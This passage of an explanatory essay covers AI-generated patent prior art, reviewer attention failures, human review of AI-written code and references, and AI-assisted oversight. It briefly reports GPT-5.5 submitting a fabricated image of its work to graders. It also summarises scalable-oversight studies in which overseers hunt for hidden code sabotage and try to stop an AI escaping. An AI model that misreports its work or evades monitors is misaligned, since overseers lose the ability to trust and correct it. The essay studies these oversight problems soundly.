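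Language models can also write the disclosures themselves. Live in the Future's *107,000 AI-Generated Paragraphs Are Trying to Kill Patent Trolls* (2026), a blog post in favor of the idea, estimates that a detailed disclosure costs about 10 cents. At that price, combining 500 machine learning techniques with 200 industries and 50 ways of deploying them would produce 5 million disclosures for $500,000. The post assumes that 10 percent would be good enough to block a patent, but admits it has no data to support this. Storing the text is also cheap, and Villasenor's *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards* (2024) cites a cloud service with about 2,000 gigabytes of storage for $460 a month.

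Villasenor worries that some publishers will want patents for themselves. US law gives inventors a year to apply for a patent after they publish an invention, while the publication immediately blocks everyone else from patenting it. A company could publish an enormous database, use AI to search it for good ideas, and apply within the year for patents on inventions that nobody at the company had noticed when it published them. The plan works only if the database counts as prior art.

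### What a text must do to count

US law denies a patent on anything described in a printed publication, or otherwise available to the public, before the applicant filed. The statute doesn't require the publication to have a human author. But the text has to be accessible to the public, and posting it online isn't always enough. Courts ask whether people with ordinary skill in the field could have found it with reasonable diligence.

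The Federal Circuit has accepted as prior art an online article about electronic voting that no general search engine had indexed, because people in the field knew the website that carried it. In *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), it rejected a graduate student's report on a university web page because Groupon hadn't shown that a search engine would have found the report or that people in the field would have known to look there. Earlier, in *In re Cronyn* (1989), the court decided that a library catalog listing documents only by author and title hadn't meaningfully indexed them.

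A text that discloses a whole invention must also be *enabling*, meaning that it teaches a skilled person to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. Hattenbach and Glucoft illustrate this with an 1895 Supreme Court case about a light bulb patent. The inventors had made filaments from carbonized paper and wood but claimed all "fibrous or textile material". The court held the patent invalid because many fibers don't work and the patent didn't explain how to identify the ones that do.

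In *In re Antor Media* (2012), the Federal Circuit allowed examiners to presume that a publication is enabling unless the applicant shows otherwise. Crouch, who writes the patent law blog Patently-O, explains that this presumption originally covered patents, which an examiner had already checked, and that courts later extended it to all publications. The USPTO applies it whether a person or a machine wrote the text, according to its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

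The requirement is also looser for obviousness. Even a description of a device that doesn't work is prior art for whatever it teaches, so an examiner can combine it with a better document. A generated text with serious gaps could therefore still help defeat a patent.

### Two samples from All Prior Art

Schneider quotes one of All Prior Art's disclosures in full. It begins with a wearable device with a battery inside its detachable strap, then jumps to a test device with a memory, a software process that searches for an object, a treatment for pests in soil, some offset strips and a way of crimping a battery case. Its title is a string of digits and letters that begins with a time stamp for April 20, 2016. Another sample, generated 96 seconds earlier and quoted on MetaFilter, combines a pressure vessel lid with the seeds of a particular soybean variety and a method of focusing a camera.

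Someone designing a smartwatch would have no reason to look for ideas on this site. But a search for "detachable battery strap" might lead to the first sample if a search engine had indexed the page. Supporters could argue that this is enough, because the court in *Blue Calypso* mentioned that there was no evidence that "any combination of search words" would have found the student's report. Villasenor points out that a publisher could post a list of search queries that lead to each of its pages.

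He thinks the argument should fail, because an index isn't meaningful if people need to know what a text says before they can find it. His view seems more faithful to the idea of reasonable diligence. An examiner might still find the sample easily by taking search terms from the new application, but the legal test is whether people working in the field could have found it.

The samples do worse on enablement. A skilled engineer might be able to build a simple battery strap from the first sentence. But that sentence appears to come from an existing patent document, which was already prior art and presumably explains the strap in more detail. Only the combination is new, and the text doesn't explain how a battery strap and a soil treatment would work together. The second sample names a soybean variety without saying how to breed it. Nutter cites the patent office's manual for examiners, under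 which naming something isn't enough if a skilled person couldn't produce it without undue experimentation.

A patent lawyer in the MetaFilter discussion asked why anyone looking for prior art would search this scrambled text when they could search the original patents. The lawyer also pointed out that a challenger has to explain, line by line, how a document discloses the claimed invention, so finding all the right words scattered across a page wouldn't persuade a court.

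Current language models can write much better disclosures, with materials, dimensions and a coherent sequence of steps. Some would still describe things that don't work, but the applicant would have to show that. So whether such text blocks patents will depend mostly on whether courts consider it accessible.

### Disagreement about the law

Lawyers have proposed several ways to treat generated text. Schneider offers the simplest, seeing no reason why All Prior Art's disclosures wouldn't count as available to the public, since the statute doesn't require a human author.

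Hattenbach and Glucoft would decide case by case whether machine-generated text counts as prior art, mainly according to the quality of the whole collection and how easy it is to search. A small set of good claim variants would count, but inventors wouldn't have to know about a few useful sentences among millions of useless ones. They argue that skilled people wouldn't consult a source they knew to be almost entirely junk, and that this rule would reward companies for improving their software. But a publisher could change a text's legal status by moving it to a smaller and better collection. The examiner would also have to assess a whole database before relying on one page of it.

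Villasenor would exclude from prior art any computer-generated description that has no substantive connection to human understanding. Patent law compares an invention with what a person of ordinary skill would know, and he considers it unreasonable to include text whose significance no human has recognized. This rule would exclude the output of All Prior Art, but it would be harder to apply to a well-written disclosure on a company's website, because the examiner can't tell from the text how closely an engineer read it, if at all.

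Crouch cares less about who wrote a text than about whether it advances the field. He worries that large numbers of senseless publications will clog the patent system, and that a real inventor may find that a machine had already described the invention in a text nobody noticed. He also discusses Lucas Yordy's (2021) proposal that a generated text should block a patent only if there is evidence that a person had conceived of the invention it describes.

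The patent office put 15 questions to the public in April 2024. One asked when the volume of generated prior art might become an undue barrier to patents, or make relevant documents too hard to find. The responses from industry agreed on more than one might expect:

- Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) argues that huge collections generated without human oversight aren't publicly accessible, because nobody would expect to find relevant material in them. The association, which represents patent owners, wants the office to train examiners in the risks of citing such text.
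- CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argues that the author's identity shouldn't matter. People also publish things that aren't true, and about 24 percent of patents with examples include experiments that nobody carried out. But this trade group for technology companies also doubts that large generated collections would qualify. If a search of a database returns too many results to read, it says, the contents shouldn't necessarily count as public.
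- AIPLA (2024), an association of intellectual property lawyers, asks for more guidance, examples and training, and for new legislation only if the current law becomes unworkable.

The two trade groups therefore agree about a site like All Prior Art. They would be more likely to disagree about a moderate number of readable AI disclosures in a searchable database. Such disclosures are also the most likely to affect a real application.

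Other countries hadn't settled the matter either. The trademark association INTA (2024) knew of no jurisdiction with guidance on how to judge industrial designs against AI output.

The patent office has since issued guidance on other questions about AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2024, updated January 2026) covers the office's rules on who counts as the inventor and which AI inventions are eligible for patents. The latest inventorship rules, announced in the USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, treat AI as a tool that human inventors use. They don't address whether a machine's text can block someone else's patent. In April 2026, the USPTO's list of current guidance, *Artificial intelligence resources*, included nothing on generated prior art, so examiners who find such a text have to apply the general rules.

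### How generated text could dilute a search

Generated text can take up examiners' time even if it never counts as prior art, because they have to look at a document before dismissing it. Suppose a search returns 200 results, and the examiner needs 30 seconds to decide whether each one deserves a closer look, or 100 minutes in total. If the database also contains five generated matches for every real one, the search returns 1,200 results, and the examiner needs 10 hours to look through them before reading any closely. That is half of the roughly 20 hours an examiner gets for the whole application, and at least as much as examiners now spend on all their searching.

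Few examiners would spend 10 hours on this. If they stopped after 100 minutes and the results were in random order, they would see only about 33 of the 200 real documents. If only one of the 200 would defeat the claim, their chance of seeing it would fall to one in six. They would then be more likely to grant the patent, because the applicant wins if the examiner finds nothing.

Search software ranks its results, and good software should put obvious nonsense near the bottom. But text that a program builds from patent language may match an examiner's search terms very well, and the examiner could need much longer than 30 seconds to dismiss a fluent disclosure from a language model.

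Examiners could also filter the results. The table compares some options for the same search, on the assumption that 800 of the 1,000 generated documents come from known websites, that half of the real documents are newer than the cutoff date, and that an AI detector removes 95 percent of the generated documents but also 5 percent of the real ones.

| What the examiner does | Results to check | Time | Real documents seen |
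|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 1,200 | 10 hours | 200 |
| Stops after 100 minutes | 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | About 33 |
| Blocks known sources | 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 200 |
| Ignores everything after a cutoff date | 100 | 50 minutes | 100 |
| Uses an AI detector | 240 | 2 hours | 190 |

Blocking a source works well for All Prior Art, which publishes everything in one place and says how it was made. It doesn't help with generated text on ordinary websites or in journals that also publish human work. Blocking a source also removes any good disclosures it contains.

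Filtering by date is crude but hard to evade. Nothing on All Prior Art can affect an application filed before the site began in 2016. For newer applications, an examiner could ignore everything published since language models became common. This would do little harm in a slow-moving field such as hose clamps, but an examiner of AI inventions would lose much of the relevant prior art. The cutoff would also exclude more human work every year.

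The detector looks like the best compromise in this example, but its error rates are invented. Even with these rates, it would have a 5 percent chance of discarding the one document that mattered.

A filter saves the examiner time but doesn't change which texts legally count as prior art. If an examiner filters out a generated text and grants the patent, a court could later decide that the text was accessible and cancel the patent. Hattenbach and Glucoft warn that if examiners overlooked such texts, the courts would have to sort out the bad patents, which would mainly benefit lawyers and search firms.

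AI may also make searching easier, as CCIA argues. The patent office began a pilot program in October 2025 that sends applicants AI-generated search results before examination, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026). Better search would reduce the time spent on irrelevant results. But it could make more generated text count as prior art, since the legal test depends on what a skilled person can find. Villasenor notes that a future search engine may easily find text that only a very specific query can find today.

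Generated patent applications are harder to filter out than generated websites. Patent offices publish most applications whether or not anyone has examined them, and examiners can't exclude patent documents from their searches. Crouch cites Lidiya Mishchenko (2022), who argues that unexamined applications already lead to search errors. Even SoftBank's published applications are few compared with All Prior Art's output, but examiners are much more likely to come across them.

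Generated text could also lead examiners to reject claims wrongly. An examiner who finds a closely matching text can presume that it is enabling and reject the claim, and the applicant must then show that the described device wouldn't work. The Intellectual Property Owners Association wants the office to remind examiners that applicants can dispute an obviously inadequate text without submitting evidence. This reminder would protect inventors, but examiners would have another argument to answer in the few hours they have for a later round of review.

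### Evidence from actual use

No court or examiner appears to have relied on text from these projects. Schneider found in 2022 that no federal court opinion on prior art had cited All Prior Art or All The Claims, and Live in the Future said in 2026 that no US court had ruled on whether AI-generated text can be prior art. An isolated citation by an examiner is harder to rule out, because examiners issue hundreds of thousands of rejections a year.

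Most examiners have probably never seen one of these texts. In NPR's *Can silly patents help fight frivolous lawsuits* (2016), Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said examiners tend to search narrow sources such as technical journals. If they still do, Reben's 570 million disclosures may have had no effect on their searches.

Nobody seems to have measured how much generated text slows examiners down. Crouch asked for empirical evidence on the problem in 2024, and the patent office invited speakers to bring research and data to a public session that July (USPTO, 2024). The five-to-one ratio in the example above is an assumption, and the true ratio could be close to zero in the databases that examiners use most. The office could test the effect by giving examiners old applications for which it knows the decisive prior art. It would add generated documents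 to half of the searches and compare how often examiners found that prior art in each half.

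## How reviewers' attention fails under volume

The estimates so far connect detection with the time a reviewer has for each item. But people also check less well when they review many items and nearly all are fine, even without time pressure. Much of the evidence for this comes from psychology experiments and radiology. Newer studies of programmers and academic referees record what reviewers do with AI-written work, but provide less evidence about what they miss.

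### Rare defects

People miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, a pattern psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In the best-known laboratory experiment, volunteers searching images for a target missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

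Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Even with these additions, about 1 percent of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read just the 100 added images, half of which showed cancer, in about three hours. They knew they were in a study, and they missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic.

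The clinic and the study session differed in more than prevalence. But the radiologists presumably tried at least as hard when they thought they had real patients, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

The low-prevalence effect seems to come mainly from a change in the reviewer's threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People looking for rare targets could still tell them from other items about as well as when targets were common, but they wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. Professionals were no less susceptible than novices.

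The laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for most reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that told people after every item whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Patent examiners rarely get such feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that some studies with weak results were never published.

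Rarity can have the opposite effect when people sort items into categories without feedback, leading them to include borderline cases in the rare category. Judging whether an invention is obvious may be more like this sorting than like searching an X-ray, so it isn't clear that rare defects would make an examiner too lenient.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people who searched for targets at 10 or 50 percent prevalence, and attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. In the overall results, such lapses could look much like a higher threshold for reporting a target, because someone who isn't paying attention reports few real targets and few false ones. But breaks might help a reviewer whose mind wanders without necessarily changing the threshold of one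 who is paying attention.

Attempts to correct the effect have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one group of researchers tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and working in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. They also caused more false alarms, as would be expected if people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated screening, inserting known cancers worked no better than having two people read each image.

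Naito argues that AI output could become harder to verify as it becomes more accurate, because of the low-prevalence effect. Each remaining error is probably harder to catch, but reviewers can still miss fewer errors in total. At the laboratory miss rates, reviewers of 1,000 items miss 16 of 100 errors when prevalence is 10 percent, and 3 of 10 when it is 1 percent. At 1 percent prevalence, the number of items would have to grow more than fivefold before reviewers again missed 16 errors.

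### Accepting a machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it, even when one could have corrected it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues measured it by having 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made some of these suggestions wrong.

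| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Unlike the low-prevalence effect, automation bias weakens with experience. But even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, in a laboratory test where no patient depended on their answers.

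People check more when checking is easy or when they have more to gain from being right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. For easy mazes, explanations did little to reduce overreliance, since people could check those anyway. For hard mazes, an explanation reduced overreliance if it made the AI's answer quicker to verify. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. Some overreliance thus seems to happen because people judge that checking isn't worth the effort. A longer queue would make reviewers more likely to judge this way, since an hour spent on one item leaves others waiting.

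AI can also distract reviewers without persuading them of anything false. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert programmers were given an AI-written review of the code they were reviewing. The programmers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

### Fatigue and habit

The best-known evidence on fatigue is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), in which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso studied 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a food break. Danziger and colleagues concluded that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to deny the request. The same default rule would lead a tired patent examiner to grant,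 because granting is the easier decision for an examiner.

But the order of the cases wasn't random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (2011) pointed out that the board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before it takes a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. Those prisoners won 15 percent of the time, and prisoners with a lawyer won 35 percent. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers. Lawyers alone can't explain a fall to almost zero, because even prisoners without one won more often than that.

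Glöckner suggested another cause in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016). Favorable rulings took about 7 minutes on average and unfavorable ones about 5. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases of each session will mostly be quick refusals. His simulations produced much of the decline this way without assuming that judges get tired. Fatigue may still have contributed, but the study can't show how much.

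A much larger field experiment found no benefit from changing the review order so that two reviewers wouldn't both be tired on the same cases. In England, two people read each woman's screening mammograms, usually in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same images. For half of the batches, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader work in reverse order. Among about 1.2 million women, the readers detected cancer in 0.88 percent with the reversed order and 0.87 percent with the usual one. But the batches averaged a little over 30 women, which may be too few to tire anyone. The result is consistent with short sessions preventing fatigue, but the trial didn't compare short sessions with long ones.

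Approval can also become a habit. Coding agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of these requests. This doesn't show that they approve without reading, since careful users would approve just as many if 93 percent of the requests were fine. To measure careless approval, we would need to know how many of the approved requests were bad.

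Experienced users choose to review fewer of an AI agent's requests. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them may have stopped checking every step by reflex and started paying closer attention to a few.

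### Human review of AI-written code

The best field evidence on AI-written code comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, developers were submitting roughly three times as many changes as before, and AI wrote about 90 percent of them.

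| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted (before = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers (before = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Changes that software reviewed automatically | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes at the start, about 11 got no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 99 of them got no human review, a ninefold increase. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have done about the same amount of careful reviewing as before, with the extra changes getting a quick approval or no human review. An approval without comment isn't always careless,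 because a reviewer may read a small change closely and find nothing wrong.

Reviewers didn't neglect the AI-written changes in particular. Those changes were larger, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41 for the others. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were as likely to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more human comments. The time from the first human review until the developer merged or closed them was also about 20 percent longer, but that includes waiting, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

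Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI research projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of submitted changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active accounts explain most of it. The review rate was below 30 percent for accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk. These accounts may submit many trivial changes, but the comparison suggests that volume reduces human review more than AI authorship does.

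Reviewers say they test AI-written changes more than human-written ones when they are seriously considering merging them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they spend on each. Running the code rose from an average rank of 6.0 for human-written changes to 4.9 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback fell. The rankings don't show whether total reviewing time rose or fell, and reviewers may overstate how careful they are.

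Surprisingly, the company that He and colleagues studied saw no clear rise in escaped defects. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. However, these measures count only problems that somebody noticed within a short time, so they are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but can't rule out a slow decline. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies that follow AI-written changes after approval, and for experiments on fatigue and automation bias among the people who review them.

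### Reviews that AI wrote

Overloaded reviewers can also use AI to write their reviews. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. Naito cites this estimate from a news story in Nature. Emi (2025) explains the company's method in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*.

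ICLR publishes its reviews, so Pangram could download all of them for 2026. Its software sorted each review into one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 as fully AI-generated and found some use of AI in more than half of the reviews. As a check, Pangram ran the software on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, and it classified none as fully AI-generated. At the company's stated error rate of one in 10,000, only about eight of the 2026 reviews would be false alarms.

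Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, and its check can't show whether people have since begun to write more like chatbots. Still, the estimate is probably about right as a description of the text. Naito argues in his paper that no reliable method can identify AI-written text after the fact, which doesn't fit well with his use of this figure, though his evidence concerns earlier detectors.

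It's harder to say how many referees let AI judge the paper, because a referee could read it closely, write notes and ask a chatbot only to turn them into a review. Emi thinks many relied on AI for more than the wording, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and rewording alone shouldn't change a score. However, referees chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more generous or less expert. The data also don't show whether the referees with the most papers used AI the most. In response to complaints, ICLR repeated its rule that referees must disclose any use of a language model and are responsible for what it writes.

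### References that nobody looked up

Naito's other figure comes from *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), which found that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented. Their program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several databases, then searches the web for any it couldn't find. It flags a reference only if the work doesn't exist or the list of authors is substantially wrong, and ignores ordinary slips such as a wrong year. Usually fewer than 1 percent of references failed this test, but the share of papers affected is larger because each paper has many references.

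*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) gives a lower figure for NeurIPS. Software from GPTZero, another detection company, flagged references it couldn't find online, and a person then checked them. The company listed 100 invented references in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers, about 1 percent. It mentions hundreds more, so this count is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the total.

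Automated checks can easily exaggerate the number of invented references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier estimate of 17 percent because its software had garbled genuine references while extracting them from PDF files. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. RefChecker's second search should remove some false alarms, but its one-in-twenty figure still counts likely inventions rather than confirmed ones.

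The rise in invented references is more certain than their exact frequency. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. Nature (2026) reports a rise from about 0.3 to 2.6 percent of papers in what appears to be the same analysis. AI isn't responsible for every case, since *GhostCite* (2026) found a nonexistent work cited in a USENIX Security paper from 2022, before ChatGPT. A false reference can also have a real source behind it. One research team whose paper was on GPTZero's list replied with the article it had meant to cite.

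At least three referees had read each NeurIPS paper, and some of the invented references were easy to spot. One listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". These errors probably got through because no referee read through the bibliography. In a survey in *GhostCite*, about 77 percent of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. That habit was reasonable when invented references were rare.

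Better tools can largely make up for this kind of inattention, because software can look up a reference without judging the research. Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference's papers for about 4 cents each. ICLR has hired GPTZero to look for invented references in future submissions during peer review, according to Fortune (2026).

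## AI assistance as added review capacity

Software can look up references without a reviewer's help, but most review calls for some judgment. An AI can still save reviewers time if it checks every submission and they study only the doubtful ones in full.

### How AI multiplies a reviewer's time

Suppose people fully review a share q of submissions at L hours each and skim the rest at l hours each. The average human time per submission is

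qL + (1 − q)l

If a full review takes 2 hours and a skim takes 6 minutes, reviewers who fully review one submission in ten and skim the rest spend an average of 0.29 hours per submission. They can handle about seven times as many submissions as they could if they fully reviewed each one.

The gain depends heavily on how long a skim takes. If it takes half an hour instead of 6 minutes, reviewers can handle only about three times their old volume. A 6-minute skim would limit them to 20 times their old volume even if they never did a full review.

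The number of errors depends largely on what the AI misses, because reviewers only skim the submissions it doesn't flag. Suppose 100 of 2,000 submissions are defective. The AI flags 200 submissions for full review, including 90 of the defective ones. The reviewers miss 9 of those 90, and their skim catches none of the other 10, so the office accepts 19 defective submissions. The table compares this with other ways to use the same AI, assuming that the AI and the reviewers each miss 10 percent of defects and that their errors are unrelated.

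| Who checks the 2,000 submissions | Human hours | Defective items accepted | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fully review all of them | 4,000 | 10 | Few |
| People and the AI both check all of them | 4,000, plus time to read the AI's reports | 1 | Few |
| People fully review the 200 that the AI flags | 580 | 19 | Few |
| The AI decides alone | 0 | 10 | 110 |

An AI that gives every submission a second check prevents errors but saves no time. If the same AI chooses which submissions people review, it saves a lot of time, but the office accepts more defective work than it would with full human review. In that case, the reviewers contribute mainly by clearing the AI's 110 false alarms.

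The assumption that a skim catches nothing is plausible because only 10 of the 1,800 unflagged submissions are defective, and people tend to overlook defects that rare. Nearly half of the flagged submissions are defective, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert when reading them.

### When two checks miss the same defects

If two checks each miss 10 percent of defects and their errors are independent, together they miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If they always miss the same defects, the second check adds nothing and they still miss 10 percent. For two checks with the same miss rate m, and a correlation c between their misses, the share that both miss is

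m² + c × m(1 − m)

If two checks each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same error 5.5 percent of the time. The second check then provides half the benefit it would if the misses were independent. Running the same model ten times costs little, but the runs mostly repeat the same mistakes.

Two checkers make the same errors when they lack the same information or skill. One example comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and people compare the results with a professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent.

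The center also tried AI graders in place of people. The AI graders overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, according to *AI打工大排行* by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026). In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fabricated image of its 3D model. A grader could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry, so adding graders who looked only at the image would not have helped.

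The center had calibrated those graders on older models' work. A patent office or journal that measures an AI checker's error rate on last year's submissions could make the same mistake, because the AI that writes the submissions keeps changing. The graders still put the models in roughly the right order, so they may be more useful for ranking work than for deciding whether it is good enough.

A human check isn't fully independent either if the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first. Radiologists in the mammography experiment gave many more wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion. Reviewers could record their own judgment before opening the AI's report, but then each would have to do a full review.

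### Critique, debate and recursive oversight

Researchers have proposed several ways for AI to help people judge work they couldn't easily check alone. The simplest is *critique*, in which an AI lists specific flaws with evidence for each, and a person checks the list and decides. This saves time when confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. For example, an error on line 40 of a proof may take an hour to find but a minute to confirm. But false criticisms waste the reviewer's time, and the reviewer may miss flaws the AI doesn't list.

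AI critique can also improve work before a person sees it. In the newer Remote Labor Index runs, a separate agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work, even though AI graders did not judge the final result reliably.

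*Debate* uses two AIs. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran it as follows:

1. Two debaters get opposite answers to the same question.
2. They argue for three rounds, and each can read and rebut everything said so far.
3. A judge, who can't see the source material, reads the transcript and picks a side.

Debate is meant to help a judge recognize a false claim they couldn't spot alone, by having an equally capable opponent explain what is wrong with it. This can fail if the debaters collude, or if some false positions are easier to argue for.

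In *recursive oversight*, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to work, so a chain of three steps that each work 90 percent of the time works only 73 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play both roles and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

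1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 percent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. Each model has a separate rating for each role in each game, and the researchers estimated how these ratings rise with the model's general ability.

They then used the fitted ratings to calculate how well recursive oversight with the best number of steps would work against a model 400 points above the initial overseer in general ability.

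| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. On another set, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ability made much difference.

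In the code game, general ability helped attackers more than overseers. More capable attackers were better at writing sabotage that worked, but their working sabotage was no harder to detect. The programs were simpler than real software, and the sabotage was often obvious to people.

Suppose overseers have a 200-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and the final opponent is 500 points more capable than the first overseer. If ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability, overseeing the final opponent in a single step succeeds 15 percent of the time. With two steps, each has a 43 percent chance, so both succeed 18 percent of the time. With three, each has a 55 percent chance, but all three succeed only 16 percent of the time. A larger advantage at equal ability makes additional steps much more useful. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, a single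 step works best.

These games measure how AI models oversee other AI models, one item at a time. In the older experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the overseers were people, and those who questioned an unreliable chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. This is evidence that AI can help reviewers with items that are too hard for them, but overloaded reviewers also have too many items to review.

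Engels and colleagues vary the difficulty of oversight but not the number of items per overseer. They do discuss repeated oversight. If each instance fails with probability p and a single failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure through N instances is (1 − p)^N. With p at 0.1 percent, that chance drops to one half after 693 instances. The formula uses the same failure rate for every instance, although people review less carefully as volume grows.

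None of the oversight experiments or conference trials described here varied both the number and the difficulty of items per overseer. An experiment could give people 10, 50 or 200 items to check in the same number of hours, include both easy and hard defects, and give half the people an AI critic. The results would show whether the critic helps more or less as the workload rises.

### AI reviews at conferences

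Conferences have tested AI assistance on real submissions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 that randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive AI feedback. After a referee submitted a review, two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, drafted comments on it. The system then merged the drafts, removed inaccurate or petty comments, and tested the rest before posting them to the referee.

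The feedback identified vague criticisms for referees to make specific, pointed them to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new flaws in the papers, and referees could ignore it.

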